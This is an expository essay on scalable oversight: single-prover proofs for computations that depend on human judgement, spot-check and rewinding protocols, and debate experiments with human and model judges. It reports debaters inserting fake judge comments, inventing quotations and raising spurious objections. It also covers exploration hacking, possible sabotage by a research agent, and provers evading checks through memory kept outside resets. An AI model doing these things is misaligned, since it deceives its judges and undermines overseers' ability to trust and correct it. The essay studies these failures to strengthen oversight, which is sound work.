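The methods behind IP = PSPACE fail on human judgement because the theorem does not relativize. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. The theorem about debate does relativize, which is a large part of why researchers added a second prover. In July 2026, at the machine learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues returned to a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. They looked for computations that one untrusted model can still prove correct when the answer depends on people or on outside data.

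### Why sum-check fails on a black box

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. Suppose the polynomial contains the rule "x and y" and the point is (10, 7). The verifier knows the rule, writes it as x·y, and gets 70. Now replace the rule with a person who answers yes-or-no questions, each described by two bits. The verifier can't ask the person question (10, 7), because no such question exists. If f stands for the person's answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0, the polynomial that extends them has the value

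54·f(0,0) − 63·f(0,1) − 60·f(1,0) + 70·f(1,1)

at that point, so the verifier needs all four answers. For questions of 100 bits, it would need 2^100. The prover could state the value, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against.

Other classic results also fail for some oracles. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lists MIP = NEXP, the theorem about cooperating provers, among them. Another is the PCP theorem, by which a verifier can check a suitably rewritten proof by reading a constant number of its bits. In the 2018 debate game, by contrast, the judge only has to score the final position, so consulting an oracle to do this doesn't change the players' moves or the reasoning about who wins.

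Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at Britain's AISI as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The main reason is that AI safety tasks involve human judgement. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, so a guarantee should not depend on how their abilities work internally.

One could replace the person with a language model trained to predict the person's answers. A neural network is a circuit, so the 2008 protocol applies to it. But the proof would only show what the model predicted, and someone would still have to check whether people agree with the prediction.

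### One false answer among thousands

A better encoding cannot make single-prover proofs work for every computation with an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* for the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle answers each new question at random. According to Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, the result rules out every verifier that asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does, even if the verifier can interact with the prover and needs only computational soundness.

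A simple program shows why. It asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A dishonest prover changes one of the true answers, which flips the result, and otherwise follows the honest strategy. Its messages are the same as those an honest prover would send if the oracle had given the changed answer. By completeness, the verifier would have to accept in that case, so it also accepts the lie unless it asks the oracle the question whose answer was changed. If the answers are random, the verifier cannot tell which question that is, so a verifier that asks 100 of the 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

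This cheater needs no more computing power than an honest prover, so cryptography can't stop it. In a debate, an honest opponent would point out the false answer.

### Objections to the opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs equally able models, proper incentives for them to argue against each other, and at least one truthful side. Equal ability matters mainly in prover–estimator debate, since the 2023 transcript debate works even when the dishonest debater is stronger.

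Supporters of debate answer the other two objections by arguing that self-play rewards the side with the true answer, so training would produce truthfulness and nobody would have to assume it of the model. Chen and colleagues reply that this depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold in some settings but not others. The 2023 theorems prove the claim for the problems they cover, but they don't guarantee that training succeeds. Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. If training left two copies of a model with the same blind spot or hidden aim, neither copy would expose the other.

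The soundness of a single-prover proof does not depend on the model's goals. The verifier will probably reject a false claim, but it then has no answer, whereas an honest opponent in a debate would have supplied the right one.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the computations. A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (One wrong answer can change which questions the program asks next. The later answers don't count as wrong if they are correct for the questions that the program then asks.)

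The odd-or-even program is not robust at all. In the earlier example of 90 drug studies, if 60 studies support the drug, the majority verdict survives 14 wrong answers, or about 15 per cent of the total. If only 46 support it, the verdict survives no wrong answers.

Robustness helps because a lying prover must give many false answers, so a verifier can find one by checking at random. Chen and colleagues give three protocols for robust programs and one for oracles with an algebraic structure. In the table, N is the number of questions the program asks and D is its depth. The questions fall into L levels, and each question may depend only on answers from earlier levels. The entries leave out logarithmic factors, the length of the questions, and the overhead of reducing the error probability. In all four protocols, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the program.

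| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust program, all questions fixed in advance | statistical | εND + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust program, questions may depend on earlier answers | statistical | L·(εND + 1/ε + n) | L/ε | L·D |
| Robust program, with hashing | computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Any program, low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | log n |

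The protocols with statistical soundness apply an interactive proof of proximity to the list of the program's oracle queries and their answers. The verifier then has to read only about 1/ε entries. Only the prover has the list, so the verifier asks the prover for those entries and checks the answers against the oracle. It must also check that the program really makes these queries. If the queries are fixed in advance, they can be computed without the oracle, so the 2008 protocol can check them.

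Checking a question that depends on earlier answers involves the oracle again. The prover and verifier then work backward through the program one level at a time, with a new proof of proximity for each level. The smaller computation that produces a level's questions need not be robust, so the prover could switch from one nearly correct list to another between levels. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send checksums of every level at the start, which tie it to one list per level.

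Because of the term εND, the verifier's time still grows with the program. The verifier can reduce this term by choosing a smaller ε than the program allows, since a program that tolerates 10 per cent wrong answers also tolerates 0.1 per cent. But lowering ε from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent means the verifier has to ask the oracle 100 times as many questions.

### Two hundred spot checks

The protocol with hashing is simpler and cheaper:

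1. The prover runs the program and lists every question with its answer. It combines the list in a tree of hashes and sends the verifier the hash at the top, which commits it to the list.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list matching this hash, and that the program asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers. For this it uses Kilian's protocol of 1992, a short proof with computational soundness.
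3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions in the list at random.
4. The prover reveals the entries at these positions and proves that they match the hash. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Kilian's protocol can't handle an oracle, but the claim in step 2 doesn't contain one. The claim is only about what the program does, taking the answers as given. The oracle comes in at step 4, when the prover can no longer change the list.

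Suppose a program asks 10,000 questions and is robust for ε = 0.01, and the verifier makes 200 checks. To defend a false output, the prover needs a list with more than 100 wrong answers, and such a list passes all the checks with probability at most about 0.99^200, or 0.13. With 1,375 checks, the probability falls to one in a million. The same numbers of checks would give the same probabilities for a program with ten million questions and the same ε.

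The transcript debate needs one human answer instead of 200, but a single wrong prediction can make an honest debater lose. Spot checks are less sensitive to rare errors, since 200 random checks have a 2 per cent chance of finding a single wrong answer among the model's 10,000.

The protocol as printed rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would fail 87 per cent of the time over 200 checks. If the program tolerates 10 per cent wrong answers, the verifier could instead accept up to ten mismatches in 200 checks. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent would then almost always pass, while a list with more than 10 per cent wrong answers would pass at most about 1 per cent of the time. The protocols of Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but real people sometimes change their answers, so some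 such allowance is probably necessary with them.

### One question to a polynomial

A program doesn't have to be robust if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point of a large field. The last protocol in the table uses this to reduce the number of questions to one.

The prover finds a polynomial G such that G(i) is the program's i-th question to the oracle O. It then computes F(z) = O(G(z)), which has low degree and gives the i-th answer at z = i. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the program accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, the prover reveals G(u) and F(u), and the verifier uses the oracle to check that O(G(u)) = F(u).

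For example, suppose the oracle squares numbers in the field of 101 elements, and the program queries it on 3 and 5. Then G(z) = 2z + 1, and F(z) = (2z + 1)², which gives the correct answers 9 and 25 at z = 1 and z = 2. A prover that falsely claims the second answer is 26 might commit to 17z − 8 instead, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier draws u = 10, then G(10) = 21 and the oracle returns 21² = 441, which is 37 in the field. The false polynomial gives 162, which is 61 in the field, so the verifier rejects. The two polynomials agree only at z = 1 and z = 78, so the verifier accepts the false answer with probability 2/101.

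In general, a cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most the number of questions times the oracle's degree, divided by the size of the field. With a million questions, degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, this bound is about 3 in 10^30, apart from the chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. The honest prover has to query the oracle more often than the program does, by a factor of up to the degree.

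Human judgement has no such polynomial, since a lawyer can't assess a point between two clauses. The low-degree extension of 2008 turns any database into one, but its value at a random point is a weighted sum of all the entries. Whoever runs the database therefore has to go through all of it to answer the verifier's one question, and the verifier has to trust the result. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

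### Rewinding the prover

The two protocols that need the least computation are secure only against cheaters who can't break the underlying cryptography. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is wise to rely on this when the cheater may be a very capable AI system. They cite results, found by AI systems and still under review, that would speed up attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography if correct. The July 2026 protocols use hash functions and lattice problems, which such attacks would not directly break, but a very capable AI system might find a way to break these too.

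The protocol that Guan and colleagues published in October 2026 covers robust programs and uses no cryptography. People who oversee an AI model often control the machine it runs on, so they can save the model's state and restore it later. The prover computes a long, encoded record of the computation, including the oracle's answers, but doesn't send it. To read a symbol of the record, the verifier restores the prover to the state it was in just after fixing the record, then asks for that symbol. Because the prover has no memory of the verifier's other requests, its replies are the same as if it had written down the whole record in advance, and the verifier can test them as it would test a written text. The 2020 cross-examination method used saved copies of a debater in the same way, but an opponent had to ask the questions.

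This protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier reads the program's circuit once and can then check any number of runs. Each check takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and about 1/ε oracle queries. The honest prover's time grows linearly with the circuit's size. In a test on a hash computation without an oracle, a prover that the verifier could rewind ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as one that used the same proof system with hashing. Part of the gain comes from a lower security level, which is acceptable because a prover under rewinding has one attempt per conversation, while a cheater who produces a non-interactive proof can retry in private until the hash produces easy challenges.

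The guarantee no longer holds if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. A model could do this by writing to a shared disk or sending messages over the internet, so the verifier must cut off such access during the check.

### Signed answers

Other people may want to check a result later, without access to the model or the oracle. In November 2026 Goldwasser and Kalai constructed short proofs that a prover can extend after each step of a long computation, so an AI system in a long conversation does not have to restart the proof each time. For robust computations, their verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. A prover that knew which ones could give those answers correctly and falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove a matching limit, even for a simple majority vote. If the shared public data is much shorter than the input, no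 public verifier that works without randomness can make far fewer queries than the computation does.

Neither robustness nor secrecy is necessary if the oracle signs each answer together with the question. The prover would have to forge a signature to change an answer, so the cheating strategy behind the impossibility result no longer works. Anyone can check the proof without asking the oracle anything. This suits a database or a commercial service, which can sign its replies automatically. It saves no effort when the oracle is human, because people would have to give and sign every answer that the program uses. A program that asks lawyers 10,000 questions would need all 10,000 answered, while spot checks need a few hundred answers. Signed answers can also be wrong, since a signature only shows where an answer came from.

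### Which tasks are robust?

Robustness, like stability in prover–estimator debate, seems a natural condition to Chen and colleagues when the oracle represents fallible human judgement. They suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people.

Repeating questions is of limited help, because it increases the number of lies a cheater needs but increases the number of questions by the same factor or more. The program described earlier puts each of a contract's 1,000 clauses to 101 people and approves the contract only if a majority finds every clause sound. Suppose one clause is unsound and all 101 people say so. A liar has to falsify 51 of these answers, so the program tolerates 50 wrong answers out of 101,000, or 0.05 per cent. The verifier then needs 4,040 spot checks, although asking one person about each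 clause would take only 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory.

Robustness can also depend on the input, as in the example of the 90 studies, and the verifier may be unable to tell whether a given case is close. For a vote, the verifier could require proof of a clear margin. If 60 per cent of the answers on the prover's list are yes, and spot checks rule out errors in more than 5 per cent of the list, then at least 55 per cent of the true answers are yes. A margin is harder to define for most programs, because they do more than count answers.

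The first implementation of such a protocol leaves the question open. Guan and colleagues reused the judge from the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, which sees only six pixels of an image. Their program runs the judge on up to 67 million random selections of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote on whether the image shows a given digit. At every program size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions to the judge for an error probability of about one in a trillion. Checking took less time than running the program once the program asked more than roughly seven million questions, and about an eighth of the time at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as the program, but this ratio assumes that each of the judge's answers is a quick table lookup, and it would be lower with a slower judge.

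The researchers chose the first 50 images for which a small version of the program recognised the correct digit and tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. The experiment therefore measures how many questions it takes to check robust programs, not how common such programs are. With these images, the program typically tolerated errors in about 30 per cent of the answers. If it tolerated errors in only 1 per cent, the same formula would give about 2,800 questions instead of 76. As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest looking for realistic oversight tasks that meet their condition.

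All these protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the program, even if the verifier is too weak to run it. For a contract, for example, someone must have written down which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people can't write such instructions because they don't know how to perform the task they are training an AI system to do. The transcript debate of 2023 has the same limitation. In prover–estimator debate, the prover decides how to break up the question, so people need to be able to judge only the claims at the end.

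## Does the honest side's cost matter more than the judge's power?

The debate protocols of 2023 and 2025 limit the honest side's computation and assume a judge who answers a few simple questions correctly. These priorities rest on an argument with three premises:

1. A weak judge is enough. If both sides argue as well as possible, a judge who checks one small step can tell which side is right.
2. Training rewards whichever side wins with the computing power it actually has.
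3. On some questions, the truth costs more to defend than a falsehood.

If all three hold, training with a fixed computing budget will reward falsehood on those questions, however good the judge is.

### A budget of one unit

Suppose Alice answers questions, Bob looks for flaws in her answers, and each can use one unit of computation per debate. The judge recognises every flaw that Bob points out and accepts the answer if Bob points out none. Alice needs one unit to produce a convincing lie. Refuting it can take Bob ten, because the flaw may be in any of ten places and each takes a unit to check. Bob can check only one place per debate, so he finds the flaw one time in ten, and Alice wins 90 per cent of the debates in which she lies.

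A better judge would not change this, because the judge in the example makes no mistakes. Larger budgets help only if lies don't also become harder to check. With 10 units each, Bob can refute any lie that takes Alice 1 unit to make, but she may use all 10 on a lie with a hundred places to check. If Bob has ten times Alice's budget and is the liar, he can raise false objections that she doesn't have the budget to answer. The rules of the debate also affect how much work each side must do. In the transcript debate of 2023, for example, a false objection creates no work for Alice.

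Courts face a similar difficulty. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that the prosecution in American criminal cases tends to have more resources than the defence, which distorts outcomes.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. Alice's lie has such an explanation, but Bob rarely has enough compute to find it.

Still, the conclusion does not quite follow. When refuting a lie takes a lot of computation, most of the penalty for lying disappears, but telling the truth can still be the better strategy. If Alice can find and defend the true answer with one unit of computation, she wins every time, and training favours the truth by ten percentage points. Lying is her best option only if finding and defending the truth takes more computation than she has.

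However, a fallible judge can easily cancel an advantage of ten points. Let q be the probability that Bob finds the flaw in a lie, f the probability that the judge doesn't recognise the flaw when Bob shows it, and e the probability that the judge rejects a true answer. A lie then wins with probability 1 − q·(1 − f) and a true answer with probability 1 − e, so the truth pays better only if

q·(1 − f) > e.

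The honest side's budget determines q, while f and e describe the judge. The table shows how they interact when Alice has enough budget to find the truth.

| Cost of refuting the lie | Judge | Lie wins | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | makes no mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| 10 units | rejects 15% of true answers | 90% | 85% |
| 1 unit | rejects 15% of true answers | 0% | 85% |
| 1 unit | also misses 90% of the flaws shown | 90% | 85% |

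In the second row, either a refutation that takes less computation or a better judge would be enough to restore the incentive to tell the truth. But no judge can make lying unprofitable if Bob never has enough computation to find the flaw, and reducing the computation he needs doesn't help if the judge never recognises a flaw.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) provides the best evidence for the first premise. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide every debate about it correctly, provided that the honest side plays perfectly. The judge reads bits of the input and of the debaters' messages, and can choose each bit based on the ones already read. The messages can be any length, since only the bits that the judge reads count.

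The main theorem states that O(log n) bits suffice for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions that a machine with polynomial memory can compute when given a polynomial-length advice string, so they include all of PSPACE. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

So few bits are enough because Alice can do the judge's work. In the 2018 debate game, the judge runs a polynomial-time procedure on the whole debate. Suppose a circuit with m gates can carry out this procedure. In the new version, the debaters hold the same debate, and then Alice runs this circuit. They settle any dispute about her run with the transcript debate, in which the judge reads log m + 3 bits. This is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n.

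The theorem also establishes that a judge who reads so few bits can't decide anything outside this class. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the ones before it, reads fewer than 2^k different positions across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never look at. If k is a constant multiple of log n, then 2^k is polynomial in n, so the shortened debate and a table of the judge's rules both have polynomial length, and the table can serve as the advice.

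For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. But 20 bits is only the lower bound, log n. If the judge's original procedure takes n³ gates, the formula gives 63 bits. That is still very little to read, but Alice has to write down about 10^18 gate values.

The result also bears on an old problem in complexity theory, proving lower bounds on circuit size. If a function has a circuit of s gates, the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits, so a proof that the judge needs more bits also proves that the function has no circuit that small. Showing that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits, where n is the input length, would prove that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so proving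 that the judge must read 26 bits instead of 20 would be a breakthrough. Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps, since a randomized judge must still read at least log n − 3 bits.

None of this limits the honest debater's work. The definition assumes two "all-powerful provers", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The theorem covers questions about the number of primes up to 2^200, for which the honest side would need about 10^30 steps. It therefore supports the first premise but is irrelevant to the third. It also measures only how much the judge reads, not how often the judge is wrong. A judge who misreads the one disputed gate gives the wrong verdict after reading very few bits.

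### What the judge has to get right

Making debaters more efficient doesn't correct human judges' mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an imaginary computation, M, which generates every possible argument and counterargument and uses a simulated human judge to decide every path through them. M would take too much computation to run, and debate is supposed to give nearly the same answer with far less. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, M gives wrong answers, and an efficient debate reproduces them.

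Random mistakes by the judge matter less than consistent ones. If a judge errs at random in one debate out of ten, the honest side still wins the other nine, and Buhl and colleagues expect such errors to cancel out over training. But a debater can learn to exploit consistent mistakes. Suppose people judge 99 per cent of claims correctly, and a liar can choose which of 1,000 claims her argument will depend on. People will be wrong about ten or so of these claims, and she needs only one of those for her argument to succeed.

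OpenAI describes the last claim put to the judge as "simple enough for direct judging". The outcome then depends on how the judge decides that claim, because no later step corrects a wrong verdict.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on theoretical grounds. They call the exploitation of a judge's consistent errors "judge hacking" and suggest diverse juries as a remedy, though a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most jurors share.

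Buhl and colleagues also list what else must hold for debate to make an AI system safe. Their sketch is an outline of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to the global equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing its policy.
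2. Near this equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Several assumptions behind these claims concern the honest side's cost, and others concern the judge.

| Assumption | Main concern | Assessment by Buhl and colleagues in 2025 |
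|---|---|---|
| Efficient debaters can reach the equilibrium | honest side's cost | unclear whether the debaters in prover–estimator debate can run in polynomial time |
| Training can find such debaters in a realistic time | honest side's cost | weak evidence, from much simpler games |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | honest side's cost | optimistic about prover–estimator debate, but an open question |
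| Small errors do not change the conclusion | both | no evidence yet |
| People, and models that imitate them, make few consistent errors | judge | likely to be one of the hardest parts |
| The debaters try every strategy that would earn a much higher reward | training | no known way to guarantee this |

The last assumption could fail if a model deliberately avoids a good counterargument so that training never reinforces it, a behaviour called exploration hacking. Bob would then never point out the flaw, even though he had enough compute to find it and the judge would recognise it.

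Some remedies for human error also depend on the debaters' abilities. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting a debater block claims that people are likely to misjudge, but this works only if the honest debater can recognise such claims. They conclude that their overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### The same debates before different judges

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not, and human judges did better than language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of task with trained debaters. Part of the benefit in such debates may come from the judge learning what is in the hidden text. Carro and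 colleagues note that the results were weaker when the judge could see everything, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Carro and colleagues used the same debaters with different judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of about 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

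Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It started below 50 per cent partly because, by design, about half the participants held a mistaken belief about the general topic. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve.

With the same debaters, whether debate helped or did harm depended on which model judged. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be chance. The stronger models probably had less to gain because they already knew many of the answers.

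After the debate, people still chose the false statement about 42 per cent of the time, so they were much less reliable than the final check that the theory assumes. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven brought no reliable gain.

The researchers also gave some model judges a true or false belief about the topic and let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct view 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong view 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical models could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is weak, since the judges were not competing to win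 and the researchers had planted their beliefs. The result does show that adding more copies of a biased judge is a poor safeguard.

Models can judge more accurately than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Debate raised human accuracy by 6.9 per cent.

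### Finding the flaw and convincing the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) varied both the debaters and the judge. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version that had no critic. Their score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

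| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
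| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, but the other two results are not. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, since the second pair has a larger gap than the first but gained nothing.

The researchers say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. In the inequality above, q gave little advantage and f was high. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, and there were only five pairs, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

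The critic was also under no pressure to lie, since it was free to agree with the solution and nobody trained it to win. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this work, objected that the setup was not really debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train their debaters to win. They used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both as Alice, who solves mathematics problems, and as Bob, who criticises her solutions. They did not train the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Alice's reward was the fraction of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

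Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without him. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent.

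In a further test, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers and left Alice unchanged. Bob learned to classify her solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but he made only slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. On these problems, then, Bob could learn to recognize a wrong solution with a manageable amount of computation, and convincing the judge was harder.

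The judge was also easy to mislead. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but also left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues also found critics winning with spurious objections in a similar experiment.

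Letting Alice reply to Bob partly made up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations and the judge often believed him. Alice's reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The reply made no difference when the judge was normal.

### Does the truth cost more to defend?

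These experiments support the second premise. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him only when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. In another, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because this was the easier way to win. On those problems, the truth seems to have been easier to defend than a falsehood, contrary to the third premise.

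*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports a similar conclusion, since its debaters argued better for positions they already held. But the questions were subjective and had no correct answers, so the result suggests that a model finds it easier to argue for what it believes. This helps the correct side win only when the model's beliefs are true.

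Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* comes closest to varying how much computation a debater uses. It imitates training by generating several candidate messages and choosing the one that does best in the debate. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic made answers more accurate, but optimising the critic in this way added little. That could mean finding flaws already took little computation, the judge ignored better criticism, or choosing among samples does not make a critic much better.

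No experiment described here measures how much computation the honest side needs compared with a liar. The opposing debaters were copies of the same model, or one model playing both roles, and nobody varied the honest side's computing budget separately. A direct test would fix the liar's budget, raise the honest side's budget until it wins half the debates, and repeat with larger budgets for the liar. If the honest side's budget had to grow much faster than the liar's, the third premise would hold for that kind of question.

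The tasks would also have to be harder. Obfuscated arguments need many steps and claims that neither side can check, while these debates lasted a few turns and concerned short solutions or familiar facts. Such experiments are much more likely to reveal a bad judge than a refutation that takes more computation than the honest side has, so they can't show that the judge is the more important limit in general.

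### Which limit applies when

If a known program can settle a question, the judge is the more important limit, because in the transcript debate the honest side needs close to the same amount of computation as the program. Whether the verdict is right then depends on the program and on the person who settles the disputed entry. If most lawyers misread a certain type of clause, honest debaters will predict the misreading, and a bad contract will pass.

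The amount of computation the honest side needs matters more than the judge's power when any justification of the answer would be too long for anyone to produce. In those cases, obfuscated arguments succeed even against a judge who evaluates every step correctly.

The two limits also differ in how safely a protocol can fail. Buhl and colleagues expect prover–estimator debate to give no answer when small errors could change the conclusion, which makes it less useful but still safe. But when most people share a mistake, the debate ends normally and reports a wrong answer. Developers who want to avoid confident false answers therefore have reason to work on the judge first, even if the computation required of the honest side excludes more questions.

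With the models and tasks of 2026, the judge's power appears to be the tighter limit, at least in mathematics, where Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions faster than he learned to convince the judge. Longer tasks may reverse this. If an argument becomes a thousand times longer, the judge has to read only about ten more bits to locate a disputed step, but the honest side may have a thousand times as many places to search for the flaw. More capable models will search faster, but the honest side may gain nothing if the same models can also build longer lies.
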